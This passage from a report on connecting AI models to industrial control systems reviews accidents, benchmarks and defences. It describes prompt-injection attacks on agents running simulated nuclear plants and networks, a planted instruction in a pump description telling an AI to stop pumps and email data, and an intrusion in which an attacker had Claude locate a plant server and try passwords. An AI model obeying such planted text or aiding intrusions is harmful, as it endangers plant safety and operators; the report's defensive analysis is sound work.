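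Protective systems guard against a faulty assistant, as they do against a careless operator, because they take their own measurements. A relay opens the breaker regardless of what the assistant has told the control room. The protection is weaker if it shares parts with the system it protects. If a boiler's level switch and ordinary controls rely on the same sensor, one broken sensor can make both fail. An assistant with write access to the relay settings could also disable the relay's protection by mistake.

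Manual control needs a person who is nearby, understands the situation and has enough time. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which taking over could require more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios. On conventional merchant ships, survey results suggest that it can take minutes, partly because the officer may have to walk to the controls. Their prototype, Semantic Lookout, immediately gives the remote operator's joystick at least half of the control, then increases that to full control.

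### Harm that protection doesn't prevent

Most protective systems act when a measurement passes a limit, usually by switching something off. Many bad decisions never trigger them, as the examples in the table show.

| Wrong output | Consequence | Why protection does not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The bearing in pump 2 can wait until spring | The bearing fails in January | A vibration alarm may stop the pump, but the bearing is already ruined |
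| The northern route is faster | The ship meets heavy weather, arrives late and burns more fuel | No equipment exceeds its limits |
| Transformer 1 can go out of service this week | The substation has no spare if transformer 2 fails | Transformer 2 is working within its rating |
| The generator is overheating | The crew shuts it down needlessly | Protective systems rarely block a shutdown |

The third case is easy to overlook because nothing happens at first. Grid operators keep spare capacity so that the network can survive the sudden loss of any one large component. If an assistant uses up that capacity, there is no outage until something else breaks, and in the meantime everyone may conclude that its advice was good.

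A needless shutdown can be dangerous too, for instance if it stops a ship's engine in a narrow channel.

### Errors without an attacker

A language model can invent plausible details that its sources don't contain. If the manual doesn't give the tightening torque for a bolt, the model may supply a figure that would be normal for bolts of that size. An engineer can't easily tell this figure from one the model copied correctly.

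Retrieval reduces this problem but can introduce others. The assistant may retrieve a manual written before the pump was replaced, because it matches the question as well as the current one does. It may also confuse machines that share a name. If a station has a "pump 2" in each of its two generating units, an assistant that picks the wrong one will report real measurements from the wrong machine.

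Units are another source of error. Suppose the historian returns a pressure of 87 without a unit. If the sensor measures in pounds per square inch, the pressure is about 6 bar. An assistant that assumes bar will report a pressure 14.5 times too high and may well recommend a shutdown. A range check would catch that mistake but not a plausible reading from the wrong pump.

In Xia's recent experiment on a related task, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 could check each request in a simulated power network with a tool that used independent meters. When the data and records were correct, neither model caused a voltage violation in 62 unsafe requests, while a script that never used the tool caused two. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase, Haiku caused violations in 9 of 50 unsafe requests and Sonnet in 10. The wrong records therefore mattered much more than any errors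 in the models' reasoning, at least for this narrow kind of decision.

Checking a change can also have physical effects. In Xia's main study, the models tried out part of a change in 1,027 runs, and in 7 of these the test pushed the voltage over the limit, by at most 0.07 per cent.

The maritime results are less reassuring, but they come from 2025 models. Christensen and colleagues showed Semantic Lookout 40 harbour scenes containing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. For each scene, at least 11 people judged which available manoeuvres were acceptable. The best model, a version of GPT-5, chose an acceptable one in 68 per cent of scenes. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45 per cent, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50 per cent. With only 40 scenes, the model's true rate could be between about 52 and 80 per cent, so its advantage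 over these simple rules is uncertain.

The models were better at describing scenes than at choosing manoeuvres, but they had particular trouble with divers' flags. Across all the models, 64 per cent of answers about these flags fell into the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 1 per cent of answers about fires. Some of the bad answers still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which is sensible advice in almost any harbour, so a supervisor might assume that the model had detected the divers.

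Neither study measured how often assistants invent facts, use outdated manuals or confuse units.

### Human approval as a barrier

Many companies plan to have a person approve whatever the assistant proposes. This helps if the person has time to think and some information from another source. An engineer who sees only "Pump 3 is safe to stop" can judge whether that sounds reasonable but can't verify it.

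A heavier workload makes approval less reliable. A controlled study cited by Christensen and colleagues found that remote operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 also affected how well they took over, and lacking decision support made this worse. Taking control of a vessel is harder than clicking a button to approve an action, but a company that uses assistants to let one person supervise more equipment will create similar pressure.

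Approval fatigue is a slightly different problem. If an operator approves 50 requests per shift and one request in 500 is dangerous, a dangerous one arrives about once every ten shifts. By then the operator has approved hundreds of harmless requests, and careful reading has come to seem like a waste of time. The engineer in the mock pump demonstration had clicked "always accept" for this reason, but the story was invented, so it can't show how common the habit is. A ship's bridge provides better evidence of people trusting a machine that had nearly always been right.

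### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers thought the ship was 17 nautical miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose the day before, about 52 minutes after departure, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which did not account for wind and current. It marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, a different company, had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. For more than 33 hours, the autopilot steered by the wrong positions while the wind and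 sea pushed the ship off course.

The receiver sounded an alarm for only one second and displayed a warning in very small letters, in a chart room behind the main console. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) points out that the installer could have connected a loud external alarm but did not.

As a human check, the captain required an officer to plot the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour. But the officers took the position from the same GPS receiver that fed the electronic map, so the chart and the map always agreed. The ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land, but the officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and they did not know the GPS had failed.

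The officers also missed evidence outside the bridge. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, because the map showed the ship there. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. The second officer told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He then did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

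The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation, poor training by the cruise line, flaws in the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It suggested that the officers may have stopped comparing independent sources because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. It also cited experiments showing that people monitor automated systems poorly. In its view, the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions and sounded an alarm when they disagreed.

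Like the officers with their paper chart, an engineer who checks an assistant's answer against the historian that supplied the data may miss an error in that data. Historians can mark a reading as unreliable, but the model will not receive that mark if the software that converts the reading into text leaves it out.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The officers on the Royal Majesty had a convincing display that was wrong. Eight years later, the operators in Ohio did not know that their alarm software had stopped working.

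The software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company, failed shortly after 2.14 in the afternoon. At 3.05, high-voltage lines began to touch overgrown trees and disconnect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the operators did not know that three of these lines were out of service, and they took no action that might have contained the outage. An operator at a nuclear plant telephoned at 3.36 and 3.42 to report voltage spikes.

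By about 3.46, FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to realise that the network was in danger. Probably only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could still have saved it, and even that might have been too late. At 4.06 another major line failed, and the blackout spread to about 50 million people.

The regional grid coordinator could not give a proper warning either, because its state estimator had not been working most of the time since 12.15. Inaccurate input data caused the initial problem, and human error helped prolong it.

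Protective relays worked during the blackout but also helped it spread. They could protect individual machines, but not the supply to the whole region. They disconnected overloaded lines and generators to prevent damage, and each disconnection put more strain on the equipment still running.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and failures to act of people and organisations, and explicitly rejects the alarm software as the explanation. NERC is the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. A company can prepare for a failed alarm system or an overgrown tree.

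Operators need to know when a monitoring tool has stopped working. If a control room relies on an assistant to summarise alarms and the data feed stops, the assistant may correctly report that it has received no new alarms. A separate signal should alert operators that the feed has failed.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear control room

In these accidents, people trusted or missed what their equipment showed. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when language models replace the operators and someone tries to mislead the models. The researchers work at AIM Intelligence, a South Korean company, and at KAERI, the country's atomic energy research institute.

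Five copies of one model ran a simulated nuclear power plant. One copy was in command, two operated the reactor and turbine sides, one did minor work in the field, and one advised on safety. An attacker could send the team up to ten messages per session and saw part of the effect after each one. The simulator tracked six critical safety functions, the basic conditions that keep a plant safe. If the team lost any of them, the session ended and counted as a success for the attacker, so no language model had to judge whether harm had occurred.

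The researchers first had an automated attacker write new messages to two models, in 574 sessions each. They then replayed 149 selected sessions, with the same messages every time, against four models.

| Model | Safety function lost, replayed messages | Safety function lost, new messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | Not tested |
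| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | Not tested |

The abstract gives only the figures from the replays, which are lower. A real attacker would adapt to the team's responses, so the figures for new messages are probably a better guide to the risk. The two commercial models also rank in the opposite order on new messages. The replays used a selection of sessions, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. All four models are small or medium-sized, and larger ones may do better.

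Lee and colleagues also tested ten optional safeguards, such as requiring a second agent to confirm important actions. With all ten on, losses fell from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4 to 38.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the safeguards clearly did not help Claude much. The researchers suggest that some safeguards only work when the model writes its actions in the expected format, and that Claude more often wrote ordinary prose.

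The safety adviser had an even more uneven effect. With the plant running normally and all safeguards on, adding the adviser cut GPT's losses from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent. Claude's rose from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent, again a difference that could be chance. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests that the GPT adviser rejected. An adviser built on the same model as the operators may share their weaknesses, so a company can't assume that it provides an independent check.

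In the replays, 50 of the 149 sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have different weaknesses and that a panel of different models, all of which must agree, might be safer. Their data support this less strongly than it seems. If each model simply failed at random at its own average rate, the share of sessions defeating at least one would be

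1 − 0.913 × 0.886 × 0.886 × 0.879 ≈ 0.37,

or about 55 sessions, and a session that defeated all four would be very unlikely. The observed results are close to this. Each model went through the replays only once, so the overlap can't show whether a failure was a lasting weakness or bad luck. A panel may still help, but it would be slower, and an attacker could write messages aimed at all its members.

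The simulator is a simplified text model, so losing a safety function in it does not mean that a real reactor would be damaged. Important actions needed approval from a "human" console, but the console was a program that followed fixed rules, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a tired or busy supervisor would have stopped the attacks.

### Incidents at real facilities

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker used Claude to plan the work and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data.

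While exploring the network, Claude found a server that passed data between the control systems and the office. The attacker had shown no previous interest in operational technology, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

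An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed part of this account in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, saying that the attacker used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems and that the company has banned the accounts.

The attacker brought the models as tools, and the intrusion did not depend on the utility having connected an assistant to anything. This makes it different from the kind of accident that an operator's own assistant might cause. Dragos found that the models contributed no new techniques against industrial equipment. They mainly saved time and allowed someone without much knowledge of such equipment to recognise it within hours.

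The case still matters to operators connecting assistants, because the server Claude found is the kind an assistant would query for plant data. Only a single password protected its web interface. A company that adds another such link between its office and plant should expect an intruder with a language model to find it quickly.

Harm caused by an operator's own assistant could be much harder to recognise. If a planner copies the assistant's bad advice into a work order, the record shows the planner's name and a repair date that turned out to be too late. Investigators would learn about the assistant only if the planner mentioned it or the company had kept the conversation.

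## Technical safeguards and how well they have been measured

An operator can limit the harm from a manipulated assistant without having to detect the manipulation. If none of the assistant's tools can stop a pump, no hidden instruction can make it stop one. This restriction works however the model behaves, whereas a prompt asking the model to ignore suspicious text works only if the model complies. The safeguards that depend least on the model protect equipment best, but they do much less to keep answers true or data secret.

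### Removing write access

After getting six models to switch on a mock pump, veganmosfet advised operators to remove every write tool from the MCP server and also to disable writes in the SCADA system itself. Disabling writes in the SCADA system still protects the pump if a software update restores the write tools, or if an intruder steals the server's password and contacts the SCADA system directly. These restrictions do not limit an assistant that only answers questions, but an operator who wanted automatic adjustments must have staff enter each change instead.

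A read-only assistant can still mislead people, for example if a hidden instruction makes it leave vibration warnings out of a planner's summary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that controls on an agent's actions do not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. A read-only assistant can also leak data through the web addresses it writes or requests, as in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

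### One-way transfer to a copy

An assistant with read access to a live system still sends requests into the control network, and an intruder may be able to use the same path. According to *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), state-backed attackers and hacktivists target exposed connections of this kind. Having the assistant read a copy of the data, sent out of the control network by one-way transfer, removes this path.

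The strictest way to make a connection one-way, from plant to office, is a data diode. LMU's OT Security Notes (2026) describe a transmitter on the plant side that sends light through a fibre to a receiver on the office side, with no fibre back. An intruder who controls the whole office network still can't send anything to the plant through the diode. A firewall that lets only the plant open connections is cheaper, but replies travel back through it, and someone can change its rules.

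Most network software depends on replies. Under TCP, the usual method for reliable transfer, the receiver acknowledges the data, and without acknowledgements the sender eventually drops the connection. Because a diode blocks replies, it needs a program on the plant side that acknowledges the data in the receiver's place and passes them on by a method that needs no reply. Copying a database across a diode requires special replication software for the same reason, and the copy can have gaps because the sender gets no confirmation that messages arrived.

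SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme, tested a data diode and found that it blocked malicious transmissions and withstood outside attacks. It also found that some projects would need extra equipment to convert their data, that others could exceed the diode's bandwidth, and that diodes may not suit systems that need a two-way connection. A diode does not filter out false measurements or stop data from leaving the company.

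### Brokers, permissions and outbound connections

A broker is a program that sits between the assistant and a database and answers only approved queries. For example, it might offer the hourly averages of one named signal over at most 31 days. The model supplies the signal's name and the dates, and the broker checks them and runs a query that an engineer wrote in advance. A broker would also prevent the overload in Hawkes's boiler example.

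*PVDetector* (2026) contains a sample prompt for a read-only factory assistant that limits each query to 100 data points and forbids exports of raw data. A limit in a prompt holds only as long as the model follows it, whereas a broker can count the data points and reject any query that exceeds the limit. However, using a broker means that engineers have to write and maintain every query, and the assistant can't answer questions that nobody anticipated. A broker also can't check whether the person asking has a good reason.

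Operators can narrow permissions further by giving each assistant its own account. If one assistant reads email and another reads the historian, an instruction hidden in an email cannot reach the historian unless someone copies the text from one assistant to the other. The logs also show which assistant made each request. But a manipulated assistant can still do everything its own account allows.

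Some software narrows an assistant's permissions for each task. One such program, Progent, checks every tool call against rules for the current task, such as which account a payment may go to. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops security tools for agents, tested it with a small open model on simulated banking, chat and office tasks. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45 to 27 per cent, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

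Task completion fell by more than half on the chat tasks but did not fall on the banking tasks. A language model wrote Progent's rules for each task, which accounts for many of the extra model calls and may explain some of the drop in completion. An engineer who writes fixed rules for one plant assistant would avoid those calls. The researchers also tried an attack aimed at the model that wrote the rules, and it succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. They suspect that the attack's milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

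Restricting outbound connections limits the assistant's software to a list of approved addresses. This blocks many attempts to send data to an attacker, although the EchoLeak attack bypassed a similar list. The assistant also loses access to web search and suppliers' online services unless someone adds them to the list.

A more drastic measure is to restrict what the assistant can write. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of assistants that read security logs, tested a version that could only label an event benign, suspicious or malicious and recommend one of three pre-written responses. The paper notes that this version can't leak anything in free text. But it can still label an attack benign, and it can't answer open questions.

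### Checking actions against approval records

If an operator wants an assistant to make changes, a check outside the model can first test each proposed action against fixed rules or in a physical simulation.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based check with other defences for assistants that help keep an organisation's computer network running. It used 130 scenarios, each with a task, a document such as a ticket or an alarm, and a choice of up to six mock tools. In 80 scenarios, the document contained a planted instruction. Half of these instructions were crude, and the others imitated manager approvals, emergencies or vendor notices. Three small open models each proposed one action per scenario. Most unsafe actions were unapproved configuration changes, and the rest were requests for a sensitive map of the network.

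The rule-based check looks up each configuration change in a separate approval record, which the attacker cannot edit. It allows the change only if the record shows a valid approval and a change number, the maintenance window is open, and the tool, device and exact change match the record. Otherwise it substitutes a harmless action, such as fetching logs.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Useful actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
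|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 16.7% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 72.7% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety reminder repeated after the document | 21.7% | 75.0% | Not tested |
| Untrusted text marked as such | 18.3% | 77.5% | Not tested |
| Second pass by the same model | 10.0% | 84.6% | Not tested |
| Block on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0 of 30 |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 99.2% | 30 of 30 |

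Blocking all configuration changes also blocked every approved change. The 12 unsafe actions that remained were all requests for the network map. Every attack that asked for the map succeeded, a small example of how an assistant without write access can still leak information.

The approval check's result of zero successful attacks was largely to be expected. A planted document could claim that a manager had approved a change, but the check never reads the document, so the attacks could hardly succeed unless the program had a bug. In a separate test, the check also blocked 90 requests with wrong or missing details in the record and allowed all ten valid ones, which shows that the program follows its rule. The more useful finding is that the check rarely interfered with legitimate work. It stopped none of the 30 approved changes and intervened in only two of 120 ordinary tasks. As Shayoni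 and colleagues stress, the protection disappears if someone can falsify the approval record.

Network operations staff and control-room staff both work from alarms, logs and suppliers' notes that many people can write, and both schedule major changes in advance with written approval. A check against approval records would therefore suit planned work at a power station, such as loading a new configuration onto a PLC. It would suit live operation less well, because operators adjust equipment throughout a shift without filing a change request for every step.

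An approval record can't show whether an action is still physically safe when it is carried out. A power line that carried little load when the manager approved disconnecting it may be heavily loaded an hour later, and disconnecting it then could overload neighbouring lines. Mistakes can also be harder to undo than on a computer network, because a boiler that has run dry needs repairs, whereas a network engineer can often restore an old configuration.

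### Simulating an action before it runs

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a proposed grid action is physically safe. The program calculates the power flows that would result from an action such as opening a line, changing a generator's output or cutting off some customers. It releases the command only if the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the cut in supply is not too large. If the command fails this check, the program blocks it, lists the limits it would have broken, and refers it to a person. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a similar check for a self-learning grid controller, but its software can also replace an unsafe action with a corrected one.

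Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a standard model network with 14 connection points and 20 lines. A random generator, rather than a language model, proposed the actions. In 500 trials that represented attacks, Rafy set the generator to pick an unsafe action 84 per cent of the time, and it did so 421 times. Because Rafy chose that rate, the count does not measure how often a real assistant would propose something dangerous. TwinGridShield released none of the 421 unsafe actions. A check that each command was correctly written released all of them, and a keyword filter released 210.

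The same simulation also determined which actions counted as unsafe, so the zero shows only that the program applies its own rule correctly, as Rafy acknowledges. Rafy then let the "real" grid differ from the program's model of it.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted: loads measured wrongly | Unsafe actions accepted: lines weaker than recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
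| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the measured loads were random and partly cancelled out. The line ratings were all wrong in the same direction, so even a 5 per cent error let a tenth of the unsafe actions through. An operator could set the ratings in the program lower than the recorded ones, but the program would then refuse more safe actions, and Rafy did not measure how many.

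The calculation took less than half a millisecond in 95 per cent of cases, so the main work is keeping the network model accurate. The prototype leaves out voltages and sequences of several actions. It also does not test whether the grid could survive a further failure, so it might approve an action that uses up the spare capacity. Rafy invented the line ratings because the standard network has none that suit the test. False measurements need a separate remedy, such as Xia's check with independent meters.

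### Human approval

An approval step requires a person to approve an assistant's proposed action before it reaches the equipment, but a tired person may approve anything. Software can at least ensure that each approval covers only one action. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a design for transmission-grid control rooms in which each approval produces a token that works once, for one user, session, tool and set of arguments, so an approval to open breaker 12 can't be used to open breaker 13.

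Requiring a token for each approval would have made the July 2025 mock pump attack harder, because the engineer could not have clicked "always accept". The approval screen should show the actual arguments of the tool call, because a manipulated model might describe them wrongly. The token does not help the engineer judge whether breaker 12 is safe to open, and each approval takes time, so this safeguard works best for rare, important actions.

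### Prompt wording and injection filters

Adding safety instructions to a prompt takes almost no effort, and in NetInjectBench it cut unsafe actions by more than two-thirds. The benefit varied greatly between models. When untrusted text was marked, Llama 3.1 8B took an unsafe action in 1 per cent of attacks and Qwen2.5-7B in 49 per cent. With marking, 28 per cent of plausible attacks succeeded, compared with 8 per cent of crude ones.

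In the second pass, the same model judged the proposed action without seeing the document. This helped because the planted text could no longer influence it. But the model did not see the approval record either, so it might reject legitimate changes. Shayoni and colleagues did not test the second pass on approved changes.

The attacks in NetInjectBench were fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues summarise a study by Nasr and others in which attackers could adapt to each of twelve published defences. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but in this study most failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and marking untrusted text failed more than 95 per cent of the time. The studies used different models and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but an operator should not expect the 18 per cent from NetInjectBench to hold against a determined attacker.

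Filters that scan for suspicious text can also be evaded. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test in which a detector missed 69 per cent of attacks, and all of them once the attackers added a few separator characters. A filter that blanks out suspicious phrases may also remove text that an engineer needs, since maintenance instructions are full of commands. Prompt wording and filters are still worth having because they stop careless attacks and cost little, but they should not be the only safeguard when text in a supplier's data sheet could affect how a pump is run.

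### What a clean test proves

Suppose an assistant passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on an assistant's failure rate is about 1 per cent. An assistant that fails once in 100 answers would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. One that fails once in 200 answers would pass them 22 per cent of the time, yet at 100 answers a day it would fail about every other day.

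The approval check in NetInjectBench had no failures in 240 trials, for which the formula gives 1.25 per cent. Shayoni and colleagues report 1.58 per cent because they use a two-sided interval. Both figures are valid only if the trials are independent, but the trials used the same 80 scenarios on three models, so the evidence is weaker than 240 independent trials would provide.

The formula also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but Xia found that the independent-meter check performed much worse against attacks designed to beat it. The check had approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests under the original attack. Its simulation used the solar installations' own reports to work out how much more power they could produce. If an installation falsely reported that it was already near full output, the simulation predicted hardly any rise in voltage. When attacks exploited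 this flaw in a new set of cases, the check approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests. Xia fixed the flaw by using the limits set by the operator instead of the reported output, but the check still approved 20 per cent of unsafe requests under tailored attacks.

If a provider updates or replaces the model behind an assistant, earlier test results for prompt wording and resistance to hidden instructions may no longer apply. The operator can ask for a fixed model version and repeat the tests before each change.

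Tests of write permissions stay valid longer than tests of the model's behavior. If the SCADA system rejects a write command from the assistant's account, it will keep rejecting such commands, whichever model sends them, until someone changes the settings. One attempt is therefore stronger evidence than hundreds of test conversations. It is harder to find every account and tool through which a command could arrive.

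Most tests also cover only a single conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. An assistant that does well on an ordinary benchmark may therefore still be vulnerable to false memories like those Pulipaka and colleagues planted.

### A read-only assistant on a copied historian

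Suppose a power station wants to let its engineers ask an assistant about the pumps. The plant's historian sends each reading through a data diode to a second historian on the company network. A broker in front of the second historian offers three queries: the latest value of a signal, its hourly averages over at most 31 days, and a list of the signals for one machine. The broker runs each query with the engineer's own permissions and returns the signal's full name, unit, time and quality mark.

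The assistant has no other tools, no memory and no web access. The model runs in its provider's data centre, the only outside address the firewall allows. The chat program displays links as plain text and never loads images from them. Below each answer, it also prints the broker's rows without passing them through the model.

Suppose a contractor has hidden an instruction in the description of pump 2, telling any AI system to stop pump 3 and email the readings to an outside address. When an engineer asks which pumps are running, the model may try to follow it, but it has no tool that stops pumps or sends email. If the instruction is instead to report pump 2 as running, the model can easily do that. The engineer would then see "running" in the answer and "stopped" in the row below it, and would have to notice the difference.

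| Remaining risk | How it can happen | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| False measurements | The diode passes on whatever the plant's historian holds | Comparison with an independent instrument |
| Altered copy | An intruder in the office network changes the second historian | Digital signatures added on the plant side |
| Stalled transfer | The link fails and the copy keeps its last values | An alarm when no new readings arrive |
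| Misleading text | A signal description contains an instruction | Raw rows beside the answer; review of descriptions |
| Model error | The assistant picks the wrong pump or invents a cause | Full signal names and units in the rows |
| Stolen account | An intruder asks everything the engineer may ask | Daily query limits, alerts for unusual requests |
| Provider access | The provider receives every question and row | A strict contract or a local model |
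| Later additions | Someone adds a tool that writes work orders | A new review and new tests before any change |

A data diode protects the plant from the office network but does not protect the office's copy of the plant data, which is easy to overlook. An intruder who cannot reach the pumps can still change what engineers read about them. Checking the assistant's answer against the raw rows in the copy would not reveal the change, because those rows would contain the same false data. Anyone planning to act on the answer should first check it on the control-room screens, which take their data directly from the plant.

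## What security agencies and technical standards recommend

Security agencies favour an arrangement much like a read-only assistant working from a copy of the historian, in which data flows out of the plant and there is no permanent connection back in. Their main guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published with eight other agencies on 3 December 2025. The nine agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

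The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing law, so an operator can ignore it without penalty. BP and several Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it. Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell network or security products, also contributed. The guidance recommends a lot of monitoring, most of which would be sensible regardless of who proposed it.

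Under the guidance's four principles, operators should understand how AI can fail, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep the plant safe when the AI goes wrong. The principles apply to small predictive models as well as language models, and the guidance mentions prompt injection only once.

### Whether to use a language model at all

CISA's bluntest guidance is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. CISA considers the models unreliable and prone to producing plausible falsehoods, so the guidance would apply even if nobody attacked them.

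"Safety" here means physical safety, so a language model should not decide whether a boiler keeps firing when its water level is low. A level switch does that job. Maintenance decisions are harder to classify. Leaving a worn bearing until spring may affect only cost, but it also affects safety if the bearing is in the pump that feeds the boiler. The guidance doesn't define which decisions count as safety decisions, so each operator has to draw up its own list.

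For other uses, CISA advises operators to check first whether an established technology would do. It gives an invented example of a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and it limits the data transfer to 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth. But it sets no numerical limit on false alarms, requiring only that they be "rare".

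A number matters because failures are rare too. Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, of which 10 will fail in the next month. A model that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones raises about 60 alarms, about 50 of them false. Maintenance staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults, but it lets them decide what ratio is acceptable.

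### What to ask of vendors

Operators may end up with an assistant they didn't choose, because vendors increasingly build AI into control products. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to explain their AI features, list the software components and disclose where the models run. It also recommends that vendors tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A SCADA supplier that found its assistant following instructions in alarm text would then have to warn every plant that used it.

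CISA also wants operators to control when AI features are on or off. Without a contract clause giving them that control, an assistant could arrive in a routine software update and start reading plant data before anyone had assessed it. A large power company can probably insist on these terms, but a shipping company with six vessels may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

### Connection, testing and logs

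CISA prefers that plants push data out to AI systems, or pass it through a broker, so that the AI never becomes a lasting route into the control network. Data bound for the office should travel by one-way transfer and stop in an audited intermediate store (a staging buffer), where the operator can check what is leaving.

When AI only makes recommendations, they should go through the company's existing procedure for approving changes. CISA is more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. The agency advises operators to limit such control unless a person is involved.

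The guidance recommends testing away from the live plant first, starting with simple simulations because they are quick to repeat. More realistic tests with real controllers attached come next, followed by a trial in production. The guidance doesn't specify how many trials to run or what failure rate is acceptable.

Once the assistant is running, the operator should record its inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. If the historian records only the engineer's account, its log can't show whether the engineer or the assistant made a request. To tell them apart while still limiting each query to the engineer's own permissions, the operator can log both identities together and apply whichever permissions are narrower.

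### Fallback and incident plans

CISA tells operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's accuracy drops too far. Incident plans should cover attacks on the AI as well as ordinary failures, and include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. Staff need to keep their manual skills and know how to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or the sound of the machine.

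The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They encourage operators to explore tools that explain an AI system's decisions, but say it is unclear whether these tools are good enough for operational technology. Their caution is justified, because in Dong and colleagues' tests some models broke a privacy policy without any sign of it in the wording of their responses.

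### How IEC 62443 would treat an assistant

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It divides a site into zones, which are groups of systems with common security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between zones. The part on system requirements dates from 2013, and the part on dividing a site into zones dates from 2020. Both were published before companies began connecting language models to plants, but their method still works for an assistant.

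An assistant spans several zones because its parts run in different places. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the assistant that reads a copy of the historian.

| Part | Zone | What its conduit must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Plant historian | Control zone | Readings go out and nothing comes in |
| Copied historian and broker | Buffer zone between plant and office | Only approved queries from known accounts |
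| Chat program | Office zone | A login for each user |
| Provider's model | External zone, outside the operator's control | One permitted address and limits on what data may be sent |
| Safety shutdown system | Its own zone | No connection to the assistant |

Adding a tool that stops pumps would create a new conduit from the office into the control zone. The conduit would have to identify the software making each request, allow only the named command on the named pump, and record the command. The model that composes the command would still run in a zone the operator doesn't control, which would be hard to justify in a risk assessment.

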